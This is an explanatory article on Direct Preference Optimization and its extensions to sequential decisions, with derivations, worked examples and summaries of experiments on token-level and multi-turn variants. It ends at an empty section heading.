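# Learning a policy directly from preferences in sequential decision problems

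## How comparisons can train a policy without a reward model

Direct preference learning is a group of machine-learning methods that train a decision-making system on comparisons between pairs of behaviours, such as "this course of action was better than that one". In the older approach, engineers first use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives each behaviour a numerical score, and then train the system to produce behaviour that scores highly. Direct methods skip the reward model and fit the system to the comparisons themselves. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed for language models.

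DPO uses a formula that relates a reward to the policy that best balances earning that reward against a penalty for departing from a given starting policy. The formula contains a normalising term that nobody can compute for a realistic problem, and DPO works because this term cancels when people compare two answers to the same question. But a robot makes hundreds of choices in a row, each of which changes the situation for the next, and it is not obvious that the term still cancels.

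### A run of decisions and how people judge it

When a robot cleans a table, the *state* at any moment is where its arm is, where each cup and plate stands, and which crumbs are left. Each *action*, such as closing the gripper or moving the arm a few centimetres, leads to a *transition* to the next state. Transitions are deterministic if the current state and action fix the next state, and random if the next state also depends on chance, as when crumbs scatter under a cloth. A *policy*, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Running a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, and a stretch of a trajectory is a *segment*.

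In the textbook version of the problem, each step $t$ also brings a numerical reward $r_t$, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*:

$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent searches for a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards.

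A video game's score can serve as a reward, but a task like cleaning a table has no score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave table-cleaning and egg-scrambling as examples of tasks for which nobody knows how to write a reward as a function of the robot's sensors. Simple substitutes often fail. For example, a reward for every object that leaves the tabletop would also reward a robot for sweeping the plates onto the floor. But people can recognise a well-cleaned table when they see one, and their judgments can be used for training. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The average answer took three to five seconds. In some domains, people found comparing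 clips easier than giving an absolute score.

Turning such answers into something a computer can fit requires an assumption about how people produce them. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each option has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one option depends only on the difference between the two scores. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the summed rewards of two segments, then

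$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $A\succ B$ means that the person prefers $A$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

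The model implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap between two clips' scores is large enough. Real people occasionally do, however obvious the answer, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance of a random response. The model also leaves the scores partly undetermined. Adding 10 to both $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the difference between the scores. DPO relies heavily on this property.

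### The two-stage procedure

*Two-stage RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) uses the Bradley–Terry model directly. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in its environment while a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to raise its predicted reward. The program picked pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sent them to a person to compare. It also kept training the reward model, a neural network, on all the comparisons collected so far. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The agent learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time, and about an hour was enough for new behaviours such as a backflip, for which no reward function existed.

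Developers of language models adopted the same scheme with some changes. The situation is now a prompt $x$, and the behaviour is a response $y$. Someone may ask how to clean a stained oak table, for instance, and the model answers. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good human-written answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. The reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, minimises

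$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the collected comparisons. The loss is small when the reward model gives winners clearly higher scores than losers. In the second stage the language model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of answers with high scores. The standard choice of algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

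This procedure takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is easy to get wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) lists four models that must be in memory at once: the policy being trained, a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reward model, and a value model that PPO uses to estimate how well a partly written answer will turn out. The policy also has to keep generating text throughout training.

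### The best policy under a penalty

The second stage does not simply maximise the score. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and a policy that chases its score without restraint drifts towards strange text which the model overrates, or collapses onto a single answer. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. For a single choice the objective is

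$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The number $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

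This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before DPO. Fix one prompt and write the objective as a single sum over answers:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r=\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

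The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Dividing by their total repairs this. The total is the *partition function*,

$$Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and the repaired distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

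In terms of $\pi^*$ the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\pi^*$ the objective reaches its maximum, $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is called the *soft value*.

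The policy is hard to compute from this formula because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are roughly $10^{94}$ answers that are just twenty pieces long. Two-stage RLHF therefore approximates $\pi^*$ by trial and error.

### Turning the formula round

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Take logarithms of both sides, multiply by $\beta$, and solve for the reward:

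$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward is thus the sum of a scaled log-ratio of two policies, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and a term that depends only on the prompt. The scaled log-ratio is the *implicit reward*, which equals the reward of an answer minus the soft value of its prompt.

Now suppose that a person compares two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference of their rewards:

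$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}-\beta\log Z(x)$$

The two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel, since they are the same number. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, ask it to make the observed comparisons as likely as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

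$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $r_\phi$ replaced by the implicit reward. Each comparison requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of two answers under two models, and training generates no new text. The same cancellation occurs when people rank several answers to one prompt instead of choosing between two.

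The gradient, the direction in which the parameters move, explains what training does. Writing $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so the second bracket pushes the log-probability of the winner up and that of the loser down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ sets how hard. At the start, when $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. Later the weight approaches zero for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and one for pairs that it ranks badly wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate. (An appendix to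 their paper prints the two implicit rewards inside $\sigma$ in the opposite order, which would concentrate training on the pairs already in order. The main text has it right, as does the line-by-line derivation by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook.)

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks how to get a stain off an oak table, and only two answers are possible. The reference policy assigns probability 0.8 to bleach and 0.2 to mild soap on a damp cloth. Bleach has reward 0, soap has reward 1, and $\beta=1$.

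| Answer | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 0.8 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.595 | −0.295 |
| Soap | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.405 | 0.705 |

The fourth column sums to $Z\approx1.344$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal policy. Both implicit rewards differ from the true ones by the same amount, $\log Z\approx0.295$, so the gap between the two implicit rewards is exactly 1, the same as the gap between the true rewards.

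The optimal policy still recommends bleach more often than not, because the reference policy favours bleach four to one and an advantage of 1 in reward multiplies the odds of soap by only $e\approx2.72$. Always recommending soap would receive the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of $\log 5\approx1.61$, for a total of about −0.61. Leaving the reference policy unchanged would yield 0.2, and the optimal policy yields $\log Z\approx0.295$. With a smaller penalty coefficient, soap becomes the likelier answer once $\beta$ falls below about 0.72, and at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy recommends it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. "Optimal" here means optimal under the penalty, so a perfectly trained policy may still favour the worse answer.

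DPO reaches the same policy without anyone writing down the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose soap over bleach in about 73 per cent of comparisons. At the policy in the table, the gradient weight is $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$ for each of those comparisons and $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$ for each of the 27 per cent that favour bleach. The two groups push the policy in opposite directions with equal total weight, so training stops there. Without the comparisons that favour bleach, the loss would keep falling as the probability of bleach went to zero, and no value of $\beta$ would hold the policy near its reference.

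### In what sense there is no reward

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, divide methods for learning from preferences into reward-based ones, which fit a reward model and then optimise against it, and reward-free ones such as DPO, which make no explicit use of a reward function. The label "reward-free" can mislead, because the derivation of DPO assumes that a reward exists and that people's comparisons follow it according to the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, DPO inherits the error just as a reward model would. DPO does without a separate reward network and the separate stage needed to fit it. But as the subtitle of the 2023 DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, suggests, it still learns a reward model "at its core", according to Lambert, who considers it a common misunderstanding to think otherwise.

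Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ does not restrict which preferences the method can express. Call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons, because the extra amount cancels in the difference. They also have the same optimal policy, because the extra amount multiplies the numerator and every term of $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels. It is therefore enough to find one reward from each class of equivalent rewards. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward gives the member of its class whose partition function equals one, and that member is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. In the example, −0.295 and 0.705 represent the class to which 0 and 1 belong. The proof assumes that the policy can take any form,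 which real networks only approximate.

### The 2023 experiments

The original paper tested DPO on three text tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, a model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced the human judge, preferring the more positive continuation. Because the classifier supplied the true reward, the researchers could plot the reward that each method achieved against its KL divergence from the reference policy. Across 22 training runs, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. Both methods optimise the same objective, so the result indicates that DPO optimised it better in this setting.

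The other two tasks used real human preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time, and people agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with one another. The dialogue task is weaker evidence because the researchers found no prompt or sampling setting at which a publicly available PPO model did better than Pythia-2.8B, the pre-trained model underlying their DPO model. They instead compared DPO with using a reward model to pick the best of 128 sampled answers, and found DPO about as good or better with a small fraction of the computation.

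DPO's timing also helped it catch on. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, many groups in May 2023 were struggling to build any open version of the two-stage procedure, and it took them until the autumn to find data and settings with which DPO worked well. DPO at first outperformed PPO, but when Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully, it beat DPO in every experiment on dialogue and programming. DPO and its variants were still used in popular models such as Llama 3 Instruct, mainly because they are much simpler to run.

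### One prompt, one normalising term

Each of these tests compares two complete answers to one prompt. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, but DPO treats the entire response as a single action, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Wang and colleagues likewise note that DPO's formulation bypasses states and actions. The two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms were equal only because both answers had the same prompt $x$.

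Implicit rewards can give wrong predictions when the two answers are to different questions. We can add a second question to the worked example, one to which every possible answer has reward 1. For that question $Z=e$, the optimal policy is the reference policy, and every implicit reward is 0. The advice to use soap also has reward 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split between it and any of these answers. But its implicit reward is 0.705, which would mean that people choose the soap 67 per cent of the time. The discrepancy comes entirely from the difference between the two questions' normalising terms.

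The table-cleaning robot faces this difficulty at every step, because each state $s$ has its own partition function $Z(s)$. Two trajectories that diverge after the first movement pass through different states from then on, and the segments that Christiano and colleagues showed to people generally did not begin in the same state. The transitions between states may also be partly random. The normalising terms may therefore not cancel when people compare two trajectories. If they don't, the method needs another way to handle them.

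## The view that one loss covers every deterministic sequence

A year after DPO appeared, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argued in *From r to Q* that the method still works for long sequences of decisions. Each state has its own normalising term, but along a trajectory the term for each later state appears twice with opposite signs, once for the step into the state and once for the step out of it. Adding up the steps therefore leaves only the first state's term, which cancels when comparing two trajectories that start in the same state. The argument requires deterministic transitions, so it applies to a language model writing text but not to a cloth that scatters crumbs at random.

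### Text as a sequence of choices

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt and everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. After "use mild", the token "soap" always leads to "use mild soap", so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The trajectory ends when the model picks a special end token, and no state repeats because the text only grows.

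Two-stage RLHF already uses this structure. PPO adjusts the policy token by token, although the reward model gives a score only at the last token. DPO's original derivation treated the whole answer as one action, so it was unclear whether a policy that is optimal in DPO's sense also chooses each token optimally.

### From one choice to many

The solution for a single choice extends to many choices if one works backwards from the end. At the last choice nothing follows, so the single-choice formula applies as it stands, with the soft value $V^*(s)=\beta\log Z(s)$. One step earlier, an action is worth its own reward plus the soft value of the state to which it leads. This sum is the soft Q-value:

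$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

It takes the place of the reward in the single-choice formula:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

The same reasoning covers the step before that, and so on back to the start. These are the soft Bellman equations, which tie the value of each state to the values of the states that follow it. Once a trajectory has ended there is nothing left to earn, so $V^*=0$ there. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$, substituting for $Q^*$ and solving for the reward gives

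$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Now add up the rewards of a whole trajectory. Over three steps the value terms are $V^*(s_0)-V^*(s_1)+V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_2)+V^*(s_2)-V^*(s_3)$. Each intermediate value cancels against its neighbour, and the last one is zero. For a trajectory of any length $T$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

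When people compare two answers to the same prompt, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did before. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the tokens' log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole answer. The resulting loss is exactly the DPO loss, but the new derivation supports a stronger claim about it, since the reward may now arrive at any token and a policy that fits the preferences exactly makes the optimal choice at every token.

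The cancellation also occurs outside language, such as with a robot arm in a simulator without randomness, provided that both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. It still holds with a discount factor, although each log-ratio then needs the weight $\gamma^t$. However, Rafailov and colleagues warn that their reading of a language model's outputs as Q-values does not generally hold when the actions are continuous.

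### A tree with two steps

Take a task with two choices in a row and $\beta=1$. The first choice is between left and right and earns nothing itself. After left, one action earns a reward of 2 and the other earns 0. After right, both actions earn 1. The reference policy picks each option half the time. Working backwards,

$$V^*(\text{left})=\log\tfrac{e^2+e^0}{2}\approx1.434,\qquad V^*(\text{right})=\log\tfrac{e+e}{2}=1$$

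$$V^*(\text{start})=\log\tfrac{e^{1.434}+e^{1}}{2}\approx1.240$$

The average reward is 1 on both sides, but the left side has the higher soft value because the policy can learn to favour the better of its two actions there.

| Path | Return | Implicit reward, first step | Implicit reward, second step | Sum | Probability under $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the action worth 2 | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 | 0.534 |
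| Left, then the action worth 0 | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 | 0.072 |
| Right, then either action | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | 0.197 each |

Each sum equals the path's return minus 1.240, the soft value of the start. The implicit rewards of the best left path and a right path therefore differ by exactly 1, as their returns do, even though the paths pass through states with different normalising terms. Treating the task as a single choice among four paths, each with reference probability one quarter, gives the same last column. This is why DPO could be correct for text even though its first derivation left out the tokens.

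### Many rewards, one policy

The implicit rewards in the table differ from the task's rewards. Going left earns 0 but has an implicit reward of 0.194, and the action that earns 2 has an implicit reward of 0.566. Both sets of rewards still lead to the same policy and predict the same preferences.

*Potential-based reward shaping* explains why. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add the change in potential to each reward:

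$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Along a trajectory the additions telescope, so the return changes by $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. Similarly, if a walker earns a coin for each metre climbed and pays one for each metre descended, the final balance depends only on the heights at the start and end of the walk. If all trajectories share a start and all end states have the same potential, every return changes by the same amount. The Bradley–Terry predictions therefore stay the same, and so does the best policy, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. The condition on the end states matters because a potential that was higher at the end of some answers than of others would be a bonus for those answers.

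The implicit reward is the true reward shaped with $\Phi=V^*$, which is zero at every end state. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that per-token log-ratios can represent any preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model for some per-token reward. This extends the original DPO paper's result for whole answers by allowing equivalent rewards to differ by an amount for every state along the way, not only for the prompt.

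It also limits what anyone can learn from comparisons. In the tree, we could add 1 to the reward for each first move and subtract 1 from every reward at the second step. The returns would still be 2, 0, 1 and 1, so no one could distinguish the new rewards from the old ones by comparing complete trajectories.

The same freedom exists inside a language model. At each state, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and converts these scores into probabilities. The paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a Q-function" because its logits, suitably scaled, are always the optimal Q-values for some reward. The Q-value in that paper also includes the term $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$. Rewards and these optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. But adding the same number to all the logits at a state changes the Q-values, and therefore the reward, without changing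 the probabilities.

### What the score of a single token means

For a single token, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the optimal advantage, the amount by which choosing that token changes the best achievable penalised return. If people's comparisons of whole answers determined the return of every possible answer, up to a shared constant, they would also determine the optimal policy and therefore every token's advantage, even though nobody had judged individual tokens.

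But the theorem does not recover the reward of each token, since shaping can move reward from one token to another undetectably. It also describes an exact optimum, which training on a finite set of comparisons may not reach. For example, if the best left path is preferred to a right path, training on that comparison only pushes the left path's sum of log-ratios above the right path's. A policy can achieve that at the first step, the second, or both. Rafailov and colleagues accept that the training data determine how close the learned advantages are to those of the true reward.

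Their evidence consists of examples. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. A correct summary called the job a good entry-level position. The researchers wrote a second summary that changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, then coloured each token by its implicit reward. The two false statements stood out, and the colours changed little elsewhere. The second error was visible even though it came after the first, which the researchers took as a promising sign that the model could combine lessons from different training examples. Two further examples, with a false "busted knee" and a false "iPhone", gave similar results. The researchers planted all of these errors themselves and measured no error rate over a larger set, but they called for a large-scale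 study.

Later work used the token scores with some success. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score individual tokens in 1,000 examples and found that about 36 per cent of the tokens in preferred answers to instructions carried 80 per cent of the reward. They then trained a small model with DPO and used its log-ratios to score every token in a larger dataset, keeping the highest-scoring 30 per cent in winning answers and the lowest-scoring 30 per cent in losing ones. Other models trained on only these tokens outperformed the competing methods on three benchmarks, and small models could select tokens for models with up to 16.8 times as many parameters. These results suggest that the scores are more than noise. But training on the selected tokens also drops the reference policy and corrects for answer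 length, so a comparison with ordinary DPO does not isolate the effect of the selection.

Other researchers found the scores unreliable. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) attributes this partly to the score depending heavily on how probable the policy finds a token, which need not match how good the token is, and partly to the reference model, which can add uncertainty and extreme values. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) traces a related weakness to training dynamics. An ordinary reward model scores an answer from an internal representation that often encodes meaning, whereas the implicit reward also depends on the particular tokens. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of an answer that means the same as a preferred one but shares few words with it.

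The scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward during a DPO run. The ranking of tokens gradually approached the final one, but the top fifth at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end. A negative score alone also does not mark a token as an error, because the implicit rewards of both winning and losing answers often fall during training.

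*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit among a language model's steps, nevertheless suggests that credit assignment may be a "free" by-product of preference training. This is true at the exact optimum. For trained models, the evidence shows only that the resulting token scores often identify the tokens that matter, so the scores need checking before they are treated as measurements.

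### Searching with the policy's own probabilities

The derivation also predicts something about how to generate text. *Beam search* keeps several promising partial answers, called beams, and extends them all in parallel, instead of committing to one token at a time. Normally it ranks the partial answers by their probability. For a partial answer of $K$ tokens, the telescoping sum gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]+V^*(s_K)-V^*(s_0)$$

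All partial answers to one prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, so ranking them by their probability under the optimal policy is the same as ranking them by the sum of the reward so far, the reference term and the value of what can still follow. Other researchers had trained separate value models to guide this kind of search.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the prediction on summaries of 256 held-out Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model-written summary with the one people had preferred. Searching with five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent over generation with one beam, similar to the gain from searching with a trained value model in earlier work. With more than five beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, although GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. A wider search would not cause this decline if the implicit reward were the true one. The researchers interpret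 the decline as over-optimisation, in which the search finds answers whose learned reward is too high. However, they did not run beam search on the model before DPO, so part of the gain at five beams may have come from the search alone.

### Token-level DPO

Despite its name, *Token-level DPO* is not the derivation above but a method with a different objective. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, score each token by its advantage under the reference policy, which assumes that the reference policy will write the rest of the answer. Their optimal policy at each state has the familiar form, but with the reference policy's Q-value in place of $Q^*$. To remove the normalising term, they subtract from each token's Q-value the average Q-value at the same state. Both contain $\beta\log Z(s)$, so it cancels inside each state and leaves

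$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The first part is the implicit reward, and the second is a term that DPO does not have. In the two-step tree, left and right are both worth 1 on average if the reference policy makes the second choice, so the optimal policy for Token-level DPO goes left half the time, whereas DPO's goes left 61 per cent of the time. Token-level DPO's policy achieves 1.217 under the original penalised objective, compared with 1.240 for DPO's.

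Zeng and colleagues wanted better control of how far the model drifts from its reference, because DPO let divergence grow much faster on losing answers than on winning ones. On a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, a model trained with their derived loss reached 60.1 per cent accuracy, against 59.4 for DPO, and gave more varied answers. A second version, which scales the new term down and blocks its gradient for winning answers, reached 67.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from changes outside the derivation.

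An outside test was less favourable to Token-level DPO. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with both DPO and Token-level DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Token-level DPO had win rates of 25.9 and 23.4 per cent, against 29.4 and 25.9 for DPO. On two other benchmarks, which of the two did better depended on the model. Li and colleagues' own method had GPT-4 score every sentence on five criteria and used the scores to weight the log-ratios. It beat DPO on Arena-Hard by about one point for each model, which is within the margin of error.

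### Multi-turn DPO and the tool's output

When a model solves mathematics problems by running code, it writes some reasoning and a short program, a Python interpreter runs the program and adds the output to the transcript, and the model continues from there. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, extended the derivation to this setting. An action is one turn by the model, and the next state is the history plus that turn and the interpreter's output. Since the same program normally produces the same output, the transitions are deterministic, and the values cancel from turn to turn as they do from token to token.

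The log-ratios that remain cover only the model's own turns. Earlier attempts had passed the whole transcript to DPO as if the model had written all of it, which adds a log-ratio for every token of the interpreter's output. Given the program, the true probability of that output is 1 whichever policy wrote the program, so its log-ratio should be $\log(1/1)=0$. But a language model assigns probabilities to any text it reads, and training changes them. Without a correction, part of DPO's training goes toward raising or lowering the probability of messages that the model will never have to write. Some of these messages are long, such as the garbled error message that a faulty program produces in one of Xiong and colleagues' examples.

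*Masking* is the correction. The program that computes the loss skips every token that came from the user or the interpreter, which sets those log-ratios to zero. The model still reads the output and can respond to it. In code the change amounts to giving these tokens the label −100, which training software conventionally ignores. (Xiong and colleagues print their loss with the winner and the loser exchanged. Taken literally, it would train the model to prefer wrong solutions.)

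The comparisons came from an automatic check, without human judges. For each problem the model produced 30 solutions of up to six turns, and a solution counted as a winner if its final answer was correct. The researchers removed winners in which the model had ignored an error in its last program, since a model can remember an answer without knowing how to derive it. They then drew one winner and one loser at random for each problem. The loss compares whole solutions and needs no labels for single steps, so it cannot rank two solutions that are both right or both wrong.

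Training ran for three rounds, each with a separate set of problems drawn from the 60,000. The current model generated 20 of the 30 solutions, and the model from the previous round generated the other 10 to add variety. Each round produced 15,000 to 20,000 pairs. After each round, the newly trained model became the reference policy, so the penalty limited how much the model could change in one round but not how much it could change in total.

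The researchers tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, which is harder. All figures below are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Test | Before preference training | DPO without masking | Multi-turn DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | GSM8K | 77.5 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| | MATH | 46.1 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
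| | MATH | 46.4 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | GSM8K | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| | MATH | 42.7 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | GSM8K | 84.1 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| | MATH | 51.0 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

Masking added between 1.1 and 2.5 points. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so chance could explain a gap of that size in any single row, but masking raised the score in all eight comparisons. Gemma-1.1's GSM8K score rose from 77.5 per cent to 81.5, 82.5 and 83.9 per cent over the three rounds.

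Replacing the reference policy mattered more than masking. When the researchers kept the original reference throughout, multi-turn DPO reached only 79.9 per cent on GSM8K and 48.0 on MATH, below even the unmasked version. The theory does not easily explain this result, because its derivation uses a fixed reference. With a moving reference, each round still solves the derived problem, but the sequence of rounds moves toward maximising reward with no penalty for leaving the starting model. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this suits mathematics because checking a final answer is more accurate than a reward for general chat. The penalty was still useful within each round. A coefficient of 0.1 gave better results than either 0.01, which made the model's solutions too similar to learn from in later rounds, or 0.5, which limited its improvement.

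The training also did not extend the range of problems the models could solve. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the models found a correct answer about as often before preference training as after it. Preference training did make correct solutions more likely on the first few attempts, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that it draws out knowledge from earlier training without adding any.

### What followed

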